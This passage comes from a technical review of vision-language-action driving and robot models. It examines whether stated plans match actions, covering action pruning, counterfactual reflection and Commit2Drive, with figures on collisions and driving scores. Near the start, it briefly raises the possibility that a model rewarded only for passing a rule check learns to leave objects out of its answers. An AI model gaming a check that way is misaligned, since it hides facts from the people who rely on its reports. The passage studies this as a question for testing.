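Consistency rose most when the reward combined accurate perception with the rule check, so the table cannot show how much each part contributed. A training run that rewarded only passing the rule check would separate their effects and show whether the model learns to leave objects out of its answers to avoid triggering the rules.

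The consistency gain only partly carried over to harder scenes. On six sets of unusual scenes, including snow, roadworks and night driving, an average of 85.18% of answers passed the rules and 65.47% had both labels right. In scenes that depended on reading traffic signs, the figures were 78.84% and 56.88%.

The validator seems accurate at its narrow task. Two annotators judged the consistency of 585 training annotations, ignoring whether the facts were right, and the validator matched their agreed verdict on 563. Its weakness is that an annotation it judges consistent may still have the facts wrong.

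### Choosing an action that fits the words

A system can enforce agreement while it operates, without retraining the model. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that simulates several candidate actions for a robot and keeps one whose outcome fits the robot's written plan. Foutter and colleagues describe this as pruning actions inconsistent with the text.

Suppose a robot has to pick up a red cup and writes the plan "Pick up the red cup". If two of its four candidate actions would knock the cup over, the method can reject them. But if the robot has mistaken a blue cup for the red one and written "Pick up the blue cup", the same method rejects any candidate that would pick up the red cup. The simulation adds another risk, because an object missing from the simulated scene cannot block an action there.

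The overall effect depends on how often the words are right. Let q be the share of scenes in which the written plan is right, a the share of those in which the action is already right, and b the share of right actions when the written plan is wrong. If enforcement always makes the action follow the words, and following a wrong plan always gives a wrong action, then

change in right actions = q × (1 − a) − (1 − q) × b

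Suppose the written plan is right in 90% of scenes (q), and the action is right in 80% of scenes where the plan is right (a) and 50% of scenes where it is wrong (b). Enforcing agreement then raises the overall share of right actions from 77% to 90%, but lowers it from 50% to zero in scenes where the plan is wrong. With the same a and b, enforcement would lower the overall share if q were below about 71%.

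The 150 Alpamayo 1.5 traces that Yu and colleagues examined show that both effects are realistic. Seven plans were unsafe and disagreed with a reliable trace, so enforcement might have corrected them. Seven other traces proposed an unsafe manoeuvre, which enforcement would have made the car carry out. The net effect is unknown because some or all of those seven manoeuvres may already have been in the plans. An engineer could measure it by giving the system deliberately false written plans and counting how often enforcement turns a safe action into an unsafe one.

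*Counterfactual VLA* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) instead has the model revise its own meta-actions. Zhang and colleagues call this counterfactual reflection, in which the model considers what would follow from a proposed action. If it first proposes "keep speed" and then predicts that this would take the car into the pedestrian, it can change the proposal to "stop". This can repair a bad decision that simple enforcement would carry out. But if the model has not detected the pedestrian, nothing would prompt it to revise the decision. Erasing the pedestrian from the images only when the model reviews its proposal would show how much the revision depends on what the model sees.

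Steering with an obstacle's exact position, as Cercola and colleagues did, avoids that dependence.

### Decisions as commitments

Zhang and colleagues built the link between decision and path into the model itself. Their system, Commit2Drive, adapts MindDrive, the model whose stated decisions and trajectories conflicted so often. It works in four steps:

1. The model's object detectors produce short factual sentences, such as "Traffic light: red, affects ego."
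2. Using the images and these sentences, the language part chooses one of four decisions (stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate) and a target, such as a stopping distance of 16 metres.
3. A lookup table turns the decision and target into a numerical code and a matching speed profile.
4. The planner generates a trajectory from that code and its own view of the scene.

Imitation alone does not teach a planner to follow such a code. Each recorded scene contains only one decision, so the planner can learn the driver's path from the images and ignore the decision. Zhang and colleagues therefore added alternative versions of each scene, in which the car follows the same route at speeds that fit a different decision. They discarded versions that would cause a collision or break certain traffic rules. Because the images are identical across versions, the planner must use the decision to determine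 which path to produce.

Commit2Drive's training made its planned path depend on its stated decision. When Zhang and colleagues forced a different decision, the path followed it in at least 99% of frames, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive. On ten simulated routes, Commit2Drive's decision and path differed in 1.8% of frames, compared with 80.1% for MindDrive.

Although each plan matched its stated decision, the car's subsequent actions still differed from that decision in 52.4% of frames. The system replans at every step, so it can decide to stop and then, half a second later, decide to keep its speed. A passenger reading the decisions would often be misled about what the car would do over the next few seconds.

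### When the commitment is wrong

Zhang and colleagues also measured collisions under right and wrong decisions, although they present the figures as a study of the model's components. They gave the planner either a decision derived from the expert's driving or one made by an earlier version of the model's decision-maker. The test was open-loop, and the table gives collision rates at three seconds.

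| Planner | Follows every forced decision | Collisions with the expert's decision | Collisions with the model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 99.0% | 0.50% | 1.31% |
| Without the alternative versions | 32.4% | 1.08% | 1.16% |

The obedient planner had fewer than half as many collisions as the other one when given the expert's decisions, but slightly more when given the model's own (1.31% against 1.16%). That last difference is too small to interpret by itself, especially as the second row comes from a single training run. The obedient planner's rise from 0.50% to 1.31% is clearer, and it gives an idea of how much mistaken decisions increase collisions when a planner carries them out.

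In closed-loop driving, where the model always used its own decisions, obedience seems to have helped on balance. After imitation training, the full version had a driving score of 76.5 on 220 simulated routes, compared with 73.6 for the version without the alternatives. After reinforcement learning, Commit2Drive reached 78.5. MindDrive scored 73.2 when Zhang and colleagues ran it themselves, but its developers reported 78.0. Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement in driving as small.

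On two of the simulated routes, closer agreement between decisions and plans did not make the drive safer. MindDrive's decisions differed from its plans in 94% of frames on one route and 44% on the other, while Commit2Drive's differed in 6% and 5%. Both systems finished both routes, and each had one collision on each route.

The system can also take decisions from hand-written rules. To test whether the planner would follow them, Zhang and colleagues added one rule for red lights and one for imminent collisions. The planner carried out 7,372 of the 7,375 resulting decisions. The driving score on the ten routes still fell slightly, from 53.1 to 51.6, but they were not testing whether the rules were good.

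Tests of ORION give some support for basing decisions on the detectors' output. In these tests, ORION's language part answered questions about things its detectors also reported. The detectors were right about whether a hazard was present 95.5% of the time, compared with 87.0% for the language part. When the two disagreed, the language part was wrong in 84% of cases. For red lights, however, the two were about equally accurate.

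Even correct facts place few limits on Commit2Drive while it drives. A reported red light prevents the model from choosing to keep speed or accelerate. A reported pedestrian doesn't rule out any decision, and only adds a sentence that the language part should take into account. If the detectors miss a red light, the model can choose to keep speed or accelerate, and the planner will carry out that choice.

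Zhang and colleagues report no test with false facts. Deleting the red light from the sentences while leaving it in the images would show whether the language part can still decide to stop. Adding a red light to the sentences when there is none in the images would show how often the system brakes unnecessarily.
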